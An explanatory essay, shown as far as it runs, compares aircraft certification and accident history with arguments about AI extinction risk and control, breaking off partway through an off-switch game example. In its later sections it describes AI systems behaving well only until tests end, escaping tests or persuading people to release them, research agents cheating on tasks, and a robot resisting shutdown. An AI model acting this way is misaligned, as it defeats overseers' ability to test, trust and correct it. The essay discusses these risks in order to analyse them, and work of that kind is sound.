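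Airline safety in 2025 was slightly worse than the recent average for accidents and clearly worse for deaths. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million, compared with 1.42 in 2024 and a five-year average of 1.27. Eight of the accidents were fatal and killed 394 people on board, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. IATA's measure of fatality risk nearly tripled, from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights, but ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport* attributes over 77% of the deaths on board to two crashes, one in India and one in Washington.

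Fatal accidents are so rare that a single year's count is weak evidence of a trend. If the true average is six a year, chance alone will often produce four or eight. Over longer periods, flying seems to be getting safer. newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

### One in a billion

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that the design is safe. In the US, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's systems meet the rules. Manufacturers list everything that could go wrong with each system, such as a total loss of hydraulic power, and classify each "failure condition" by its worst effects. The more serious the effects, the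 less likely the failure condition has to be.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few deaths or serious injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
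| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million hours. It was impractical to check that the combined risk from every possible failure stayed below this limit, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the permitted risk, which came to one in a billion per flight hour.

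One in a billion is less strict than it sounds, because a fleet flies so many hours in total. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of a failure this rare. If all 100 failure conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophes. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it does not treat it as a target for the accident rate. It also warns that a calculated probability is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

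### Why a spare may not help

A single failure must also never cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Designers have to assume that any one part may fail on any flight and make sure the aircraft can survive it. They usually do this by fitting more than one engine, hydraulic system or computer.

Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours and a second one can take over. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10^−5 × 10^−5, or 10^−10, which is a tenth of the limit. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both computers, such as a fire or a fault in a shared power supply, the chance rises to about 10^−7, a hundred times the limit, and adding a third computer with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

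The FAA therefore counts any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Its list of possible common causes includes leaking fluids, a sensor that supplies data to several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance. Engineers deal with many of these by keeping systems physically apart, so that a fire beside one computer does not reach the other.

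A backup may also have failed already without anyone noticing. In one of the FAA's examples, an aircraft is lost if a second part fails while a hidden fault is present. The second part fails once in a million flight hours, so to meet the limit of one loss in a billion hours, the hidden fault can be present no more than one-thousandth of the time. Automatic start-up checks help because they find such a fault before the next flight instead of at the next scheduled inspection.

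### Three billion hours without a failure

A manufacturer might try to avoid these calculations by simply flying the aircraft until everyone is convinced. To see how long this would take, suppose that a failure happens at random with a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). If an aircraft has flown for T hours without this failure, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is usually taken to be the one that would give such a clean record only 5% of the time:

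e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 1,000 per hour. To lower the bound to one in a billion per hour, the aircraft would have to fly for about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. If each of the 38.7 million flights that the world's airliners make a year lasted two hours, the world fleet would need about 39 years.

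Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter requirement, that a system have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. If a system just met that requirement, someone testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

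Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no other information should expect after a test without failures. On their assumptions, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours. After 1,000 such hours, it has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. To be much more confident than this, people need another reason to trust the system, such as knowledge of how it works.

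Engineers can often be confident that a mechanical part will hold in conditions they haven't tested. They can test a wing under a much heavier load than it will ever meet and infer that it will also hold under lighter ones. They can also make parts stronger than necessary to allow for mistakes in their calculations. Software offers much less of this assurance. A program that handles the numbers 1,000 and 2,000 correctly may still fail at 1,024, and engineers can't make it stronger to allow for mistakes.

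### Why debugging and spare programs fall short

Software fails when an input exposes a mistake that was there from the beginning, not because it wears out. Programmers can therefore make it more reliable by finding and correcting mistakes. But progress slows, because the mistakes that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. The program became 3.6 times as reliable, but total testing time increased almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the mistakes each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

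Butler and Finelli calculated how much debugging a program would need to meet their requirement. They took the failure rates of a real program after each of its first six corrections and assumed that it would continue to improve at the same pace. Programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A correction can also introduce a new bug, which would need its own long period of testing.

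A second copy of the same program is no protection either, since both copies make the same mistake on the same input. Engineers have tried a different approach, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task and the programs vote on the result. Suppose that three programs run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. Butler and Finelli show that, if the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the chance of such a joint failure in any hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

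Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 versions of a program, each run on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately may make mistakes in the same places. These programs failed about 7 times in 10,000 runs, and the result may not hold in the same form for much more reliable software. But to measure how often very reliable programs fail together, researchers would need the same impossibly long tests as before.

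### Trusting the process

Regulators responded by examining how manufacturers write software as well as how it performs in tests. The FAA accepts that engineers often cannot test a complex system exhaustively, because there are too many tests to run or nobody can list all the states it might enter. Manufacturers instead have to define what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The worse the possible consequences of a mistake, the more thoroughly they have to do this. They also have to prevent a fault in one system from spreading to others.

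This process does not produce a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation software standard of the time, which left out numerical limits for software errors because its writers did not trust any available method of estimating them. According to *Design for Validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which depends on computers to fly, although it had certified the aircraft.

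Littlewood and Strigini thought a good process was weak evidence too. If a company's method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems out of n, and nothing else is known about it, they put the chance that the next one will be reliable enough at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system won't be. They recommended making only small changes to proven designs and keeping safety functions in separate, simple systems. They also suggested relying less on software. Guidelines for British nuclear power stations, for instance, did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed.

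Flying on airliners became safer even as aircraft came to depend more heavily on software. The risk of death per boarding in 2018–2022 was about a fifth of the risk in 1998–2007. Butler and Finelli had written that, without a major change in methods, major disasters were almost certain to become more frequent as computers took over critical work. Their calculations were still correct, because a system can be extremely reliable without anyone being able to prove it in advance. As Littlewood and Strigini had predicted, people could find out how reliable such systems were only after using them for a very long time.

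### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, entered service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets. Engineers could not find the cause, but they made dozens of changes to address the causes they could think of, such as fire, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

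This time the British government withdrew the Comet's certificate. The Royal Navy recovered much of the first aircraft from the seabed, and engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, put another Comet's fuselage in a large tank of water. They repeatedly pumped water into the cabin and let it out to reproduce the change in pressure on each flight. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a bursting cabin would not explode and destroy the evidence.

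The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including its actual flights. The cause was metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads. The two aircraft that crashed had made about 1,290 and 900 flights. Wreckage from the first showed a fatigue crack at the corner of an opening in the cabin roof, where the load on the metal was much higher than the designers had calculated.

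De Havilland had tested the cabin for fatigue, and its test section had lasted about 18,000 cycles. But the company had already used the same section to test the cabin's strength at much higher pressures. This had stretched the metal slightly around the openings and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in a new aircraft. As a result, the fatigue test overestimated how long the cabins of passenger aircraft would last, even though the test was long enough.

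Once investigators knew the cause, De Havilland redesigned the Comet with a stronger cabin, and a new version began crossing the Atlantic in 1958. Other manufacturers could use the findings too, because fatigue affects every pressurised metal cabin.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as an update of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified 50 years earlier. Its larger engines, mounted further forward and higher, tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counteract this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

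On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do when the sensor gave such a reading, so a search for programming errors might have found nothing wrong. The mistake was in how Boeing assessed the hazard. It had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this classification allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor.

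Boeing had tested unintended activations of MCAS in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a false sensor reading would set off. The test pilots therefore had an easier problem than the crews of the two flights, who had to make sense of several warnings at once. Boeing also changed MCAS during development so that it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, and important FAA staff did not know about the change. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

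After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. In one analysis, the agency estimated that without a correction the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, as instructed, but could not move the tail back by hand at high speed. They apparently switched the motor on again, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

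China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft the day after the second crash. The FAA followed two days later and kept the aircraft out of service for 20 months. The corrected MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time they detect a steep angle, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column.

In 2020 Congress passed a law to reform certification, and the FAA's 2024 guidance carries out part of it. Manufacturers who rely on pilots to deal with a failure should now verify that the crew will notice the warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. This addresses the assumption that failed in the 737 MAX, but this verification still depends on judgement, because the FAA does not think anyone can yet calculate the probability of crew errors.

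### What made it possible to learn

The losses in these accidents were terrible but limited. The two Comets carried 56 people between them, and the crashes left the engineers, the factories and the rest of the fleet unharmed. An airliner holds a few hundred people, and a fault in one cannot spread to others during a crash. This limited how many people even the worst designs in service could kill before somebody had a chance to investigate.

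Investigators also understood the physics well enough to reproduce what had happened. A cabin cracks in a water tank for the same reason it cracks over the sea, so engineers could use a tank to reproduce years of flying in a few weeks. They could then calculate how a thicker skin or a differently shaped opening would change the result. Investigators could also reproduce the 737 MAX's false readings in a simulator, once they had the flight recorders and knew what to put into it.

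Aircraft designs change slowly, and every aircraft of a given model is nearly the same, so the lessons of one crash apply to hundreds of other aircraft and will probably still apply in ten years. Littlewood and Strigini recommended small steps from proven designs for the same reason. But they warned that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that was not built for it. The 737 MAX had a similar problem, because decades of experience with older versions provided little evidence about MCAS.

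Someone other than the manufacturer also has to find out what went wrong. De Havilland could cite a successful fatigue test, and Boeing could cite an assessment that the hazard was manageable. Many countries leave accident investigations to an agency that neither builds nor certifies aircraft and so has less reason to defend the original decision. The findings are useful to other airlines only if they arrive in time, and according to AVweb, IATA is worried that late reports are holding back improvements.

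Finally, a regulator can order a whole fleet to stop flying. An airliner must land within hours, before its fuel runs out, and cannot take off again without a crew. Grounding a fleet is therefore always physically possible, although it is expensive and regulators may hesitate. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after its first crash, more than four months before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed.

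## The aeroplane analogy and its competing uses

People use the history of flight to support three conclusions about AI. The mildest is that society already relies on technology that sometimes fails, so AI doesn't have to be perfect before people use it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument about the printing press in a TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*. He said printing let people spread misinformation, but its benefits were so great that society might want to live with the risk. He also said Facebook's software had gone from detecting about 25% of hate speech to 95% in around five years, and still made mistakes. Facebook can tolerate missing one hateful post in twenty because moderators can delete it later, but nobody would accept that failure rate for an airliner's landings.

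This argument therefore works only where people can tolerate or repair the failures. LeCun accepted that there is no trade-off for anyone who thinks the risk is existential, meaning it could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. But he called that view "a big jump" and saw no such risk in the AI of the time.

LeCun's own comparison with aircraft is about testing. He said that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine someone switching on a superintelligence and immediately losing control of it. He compared this to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and fly it with a thousand people on board without testing it first. Airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering, and he expects the same of AI. TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. If LeCun is right, people may one day have good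 reason to trust a superintelligence that developers have tested thoroughly, but his comparison gives them no reason to trust an untested one.

The third use of the analogy is a warning. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a 2023 New York Times essay by Yuval Harari and others, asks readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it said it had a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. According to the passage reprinted in *On the hazards of artificial intelligence* (2023), technology companies are racing to put all of humanity on that plane. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* used a similar image in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. In that version, Boeing's head of safety says the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten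 chance of ending in catastrophe.

A 10% chance of death is more than a million times the actual risk per boarding in 2018–2022, so hardly anyone would board a plane with that risk. Whether the comparison with AI is fair depends largely on what the 10% means.

### Where the 10% comes from

The figure in the essay comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. Many of these researchers had probably never worked on the most advanced models, so "the engineers who built the plane" is a loose description.

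AI Impacts told respondents to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

| Effect on humanity | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% |
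| On balance bad | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 14% |

Of the respondents, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while 25% gave it no chance. On average, they put the chance of good outcomes at 50% and of bad ones at 31%. The question about boarding the plane leaves out the possible benefits, since a safe flight only gets passengers to their destination.

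"Extremely bad" is also vague. To find out what people meant by it, AI Impacts asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second figure should be lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be due to chance, or to people finding a more specific scenario more believable.

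The essay says that half of those surveyed gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. That figure matches the answers to a question about failing to control AI, which only some respondents answered. The median for the same disaster from any cause was half as high.

People have since simplified the result further. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, told the broadcaster TVW that the median view among researchers was about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". But the question also covers permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

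### The later surveys

In 2023, AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six and received 2,778 responses. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, according to results quoted by IFLScience. The wider pool of researchers may explain some of the fall. The median probability given for human extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

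AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The essay's statement that half of researchers gave at least 10% therefore describes the December 2024 answers better than those from 2022.

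In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. But respondents do seem to agree that the risk is far higher than anyone would accept from an aircraft, since at least half of them thought so.

### Who answered, and what they were asked

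Several researchers criticised the 2023 AI Impacts survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought that many were written from the point of view of people who already expected disaster, and that some made respondents assume a level of machine intelligence that not every researcher expects. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, complained that the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell objected that the sample left out AI ethics conferences, and suspected that senior people with full inboxes were less likely to reply. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations concerned about existential risk.

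Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to many such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

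This is good evidence that a few committed worriers did not produce the median, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias. Paul Christiano, commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others. If 24 of every 100 researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, they would then make up 72 of every 148 respondents, or 49%, which is about what AI Impacts found in 2022. So the true share could have been about half the reported one. Even so, it would be remarkable if a quarter of the people in a field thought their work had at least a 10% chance of ending so badly.

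A self-selected sample can give a completely different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who were asked nearly the same question at a public event on the subject at Harvard. Their average answer before the event began was 50.5%.

The way people give their answers may matter even more. In one study that Grace discusses, people saw examples of very unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace knows of no other study that has found this effect, and she finds it hard to see why someone who meant one in a million would write 5%. Still, an aircraft's accident rate does not depend on how a question is worded, as these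 estimates may.

### The one thing that worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey of 4,260 researchers, seems to contradict AI Impacts. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

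Some of the other answers overlap with what AI Impacts asked about. The team put 4.0% of the answers in the category for alignment and control, and 1.0% in the one for disempowerment. These figures can't be added to the 3.4% because one answer could go in up to three categories. Between 4.0% and 8.4% of the answers fell into at least one of these three, which is still a small minority.

The results are compatible because they measure different things. A researcher may think that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction but name misinformation as the main worry because it is already happening.

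In her article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Ananya Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the team did not ask people how likely they thought extinction was.

Both surveys also had low response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from 4,260 people, 4.3% of the 99,516 they had invited. The equivalent figure for AI Impacts' latest survey is about 8%.

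Even two forecasts of "catastrophe" may refer to very different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Their examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a cyberattack could cause without killing anyone.

A forecast of AI risk also includes a guess about what people will do. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book warning against superintelligence, objects to single probabilities for this reason. One person may give a high number because they think nobody could prevent the disaster, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. Someone who expects governments to ban dangerous systems may give a low number, and it would be a mistake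 to use that forecast as an argument against a ban.

### Five airliners a day

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel estimates that the risk of AI is at least 4,000 times that of flying, and compares it to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day.

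The two figures are consistent. Noetel says commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000. This is about 1,640 deaths a day, or five aircraft carrying roughly 330 people each.

How Noetel got the 4,000 is less clear. He says expert forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, but his article doesn't show how he turned this into deaths. One way is to multiply the probability by the number of people who would die, then divide by the 75 years to 2100. The answer depends heavily on how many of the world's 8.3 billion people a catastrophe would kill.

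| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Share of humanity killed | Average deaths a year | Compared with 150 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | One in ten | 220,000 | 1,500 times |
| 2% | Everyone | 2.2 million | 15,000 times |
| 12% | One in ten | 1.3 million | 8,900 times |
| 12% | Everyone | 13 million | 89,000 times |

Noetel's figure is within this range, and a 2% chance of losing a little over a quarter of humanity would produce it. So 4,000 is a possible result, but an equally careful person could get one several times higher or lower. The result also depends on the aviation figure used. Crashes killed 394 people on board in 2025, and 600,000 is only about 1,500 times that.

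Averaging also hides how differently the deaths would happen. If five airliners crashed every day, investigators would have wreckage to examine on the first day, and governments would ground all flights within days. A 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 most likely means no such deaths for 75 years, and otherwise an enormous number at once. People would have no steady series of accidents to learn from. Noetel calls this the risk that Australians "currently face", but the forecasts concern the rest of the century and include systems that nobody has built.

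The survey's questions about trade-offs are better evidence of what people want. Eighty per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These answers are hypothetical, and respondents give up nothing by being cautious in a survey. But the answers suggest that many people would refuse a risk well below the 10% in the New York Times essay, even for a large reward.

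### How far a flight resembles the development of superintelligence

A passenger who distrusts an aircraft can stay at home. In a UBS survey that Nusca (2017) reported, 54% of passengers said they would refuse to board a remote-controlled plane, although the savings could have cut American fares by about a tenth. But a person who refuses to use a superintelligent AI would be exposed to the same catastrophe as everyone else. This helps to explain an apparent contradiction in a YouGov survey of Americans described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Fifty-three per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them helpful. Giving up a chatbot would deprive them of that help and hardly reduce the risk.

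Governments and companies do have a choice, because they can slow or stop the development of AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted them to do so. The decision also depends on what happens if nobody boards. The aeroplane question assumes that staying on the ground is safe, but someone who expects AI to cure fatal diseases may disagree. A healthy traveller would refuse a 10% risk of death, while a patient with a fatal tumour might accept an operation with the same risk. Even then, if the patient can wait, there is reason to make the operation safer first.

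The possible losses also differ in size. People learned from air crashes, but an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. A risk that people accept in an aircraft may therefore be too high for a superintelligence, and LeCun's comparison holds only if early AI failures stay small.

Aircraft engineers who predicted a 10% chance of a crash could presumably say which part might break, but the forecasts of extinction have much less detail behind them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, responds to the suggestion that an AI could design a deadly virus by explaining that someone must still assemble it in the right order and at the right temperature, and that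 one mistake can ruin it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence could trick a person into building the virus and releasing it.

Xing's objection is a good reason to doubt that this particular plan would be easy, and it makes any precise probability less credible, but it does not make the danger negligible. After the first Comet crash, engineers didn't know why the aircraft had broken up, but that was not a reason to put passengers back on board. Unlike people who worry about superintelligence, though, they knew from the wreck that something was wrong.

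Inspecting an aircraft also does not change how it behaves. A crack in the metal grows the same way whether or not anyone is looking for it, so an inspection that finds such cracks today will probably find them next year. A superintelligence might work out how people test it and behave well until the tests are over. LeCun argues that this need not happen, because designers can build in objectives that a system has to obey. He compares writing these objectives to writing laws for people. But clever people find loopholes in laws, and courts deal with them afterwards, when legislators still have the power to change the rules.

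This difference weakens another part of LeCun's argument. In the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he said that a better turbojet is a safer one, and that making AI better likewise means making it more controllable. Running without failure is a large part of what makes a jet engine good, but an AI could become much better at achieving goals while its goals remained wrong, which would make it more dangerous. LeCun would not call that a better AI, but customers may not be able to tell the difference until it causes harm.

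Finally, engineers can test a jet engine on a stand, where it can explode without killing any passengers. People can test an AI this safely only if they would still be in control after a failure. If the system could escape from the test or persuade someone to release it, the test itself could endanger the public.

### How often AI agents fail

People who say that AI is already reliable enough for a particular job can at least support this with measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives agents tasks of different lengths and records how long skilled people need for each one. It then estimates the length of task an agent completes 50% of the time and the shorter length it completes 80% of the time, though both success rates would be too low for an airline's autopilot.

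A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. Suppose an agent completes half of all tasks that take a person ten hours, and is equally likely to go wrong at any point in a task. Its failure rate is then ln(2)/10, or about 0.07 per hour of human work. The table shows how short a task must be for the agent to succeed more often.

| Required success rate | Longest suitable task |
|---|---|
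| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |
| 99.9999999% (one failure in a billion) | About 50 millionths of a second |

The lower rows are only an illustration, since real agents do not fail at a perfectly steady rate, but they show why an agent that succeeds at a day-long task half the time may still need someone to check almost everything it does.

However, METR and aviation count different kinds of failure. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to failures that would destroy an aircraft, while an agent fails a METR task if, say, its program gives the wrong result. Usually someone can discard the program and run the agent again. A fairer comparison would use only the agent's most harmful mistakes, but how much harm a mistake does depends on what the agent has access to. A mistake that is harmless in a test may be very expensive in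 a bank's payment system.

Chen and colleagues found that their research agents cheated in about one in 40 attempts, and this kind of failure is more relevant to control. A regulator would probably ground an airline that falsified one safety check in 40, even if no aircraft had crashed.

Better results on METR's tasks would not settle whether humans could control a superintelligent AI, because a more reliable system would also be more likely to succeed if it tried to escape.

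### What LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about

Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy differ mainly over how quickly AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures. LeCun expects gradual progress, in which developers first build systems about as smart as a cat and add safeguards as they go. Yampolskiy doubts that the safeguards for one version will work on the next. The researchers' language models concluded that the conflict between LeCun's turbojet analogy and Yampolskiy's perpetual motion analogy came from this disagreement about progress and would disappear if the two men resolved it. That conclusion seems too simple, because Yampolskiy's analogy also relies on the belief that one failure might be final, which he could still hold even if progress were slow.

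In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median respondent thought that once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, there was a 10% chance they would be vastly better at every profession within two years, and a 60% chance within 30 years. So the survey behind the warning about a 10% risk also gives some support to LeCun's view that progress will be gradual. But respondents in 2022 gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply by 2059, and by December 2024 that date had moved up to 2042. Gradual progress may still be too fast if each new system arrives before people have learned from the last one.

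LeCun thinks people could recover if some AI systems went wrong, because there would be many systems and people could use the good ones against the bad. He imagines that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other systems, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. He also says that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

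Spam filters let some spam through, but they are still useful because a single unwanted email does little damage and helps engineers improve the filter. An AI assistant could protect people in the same way against many small attacks. But LeCun's answer also requires the assistant to work the first time against an attack that could permanently take control from people, and the good systems to be at least as capable as the bad ones at that moment.

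The two men's analogies may therefore each fit a different future. If AI improves slowly and its failures stay small, developers can learn from them as aircraft engineers did. If an early failure could be final, slow progress helps only when weaker systems reveal the faults that would matter in stronger ones. LeCun's argument for testing a jet before it carries passengers applies in both cases, but in the second, developers would need evidence from safer tests that the first dangerous system will stay under control.

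## Designing and demonstrating control before deployment

The most defensible reply to Yampolskiy is that before developers give an AI enough power to do catastrophic harm, they have to show that people can control that particular system in the setting where it will work, not that every possible AI is controllable. If they can't, they withhold the power. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because it means only that no general method can check every program, and people can still design particular programs to be easy to check.

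Some of the gravest warnings are compatible with this reply. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", as Axios reported. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly argues in *The Problem* (2024) that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like their current understanding or methods. Neither warning rules out better methods, but developers would have to find them and learn whether they work before anything important depends on them.

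### The off-switch game

A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a goal that would give a machine a reason to leave the switch alone. Their machine tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is, so it can learn something from the person's decision to switch it off.

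In the game, the machine is considering an action that has some value U to the person. The person knows U, while the machine knows only how likely each possible value is. The machine has three options:

- It can act at once and prevent the person from interfering, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

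Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The average value of acting at once is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

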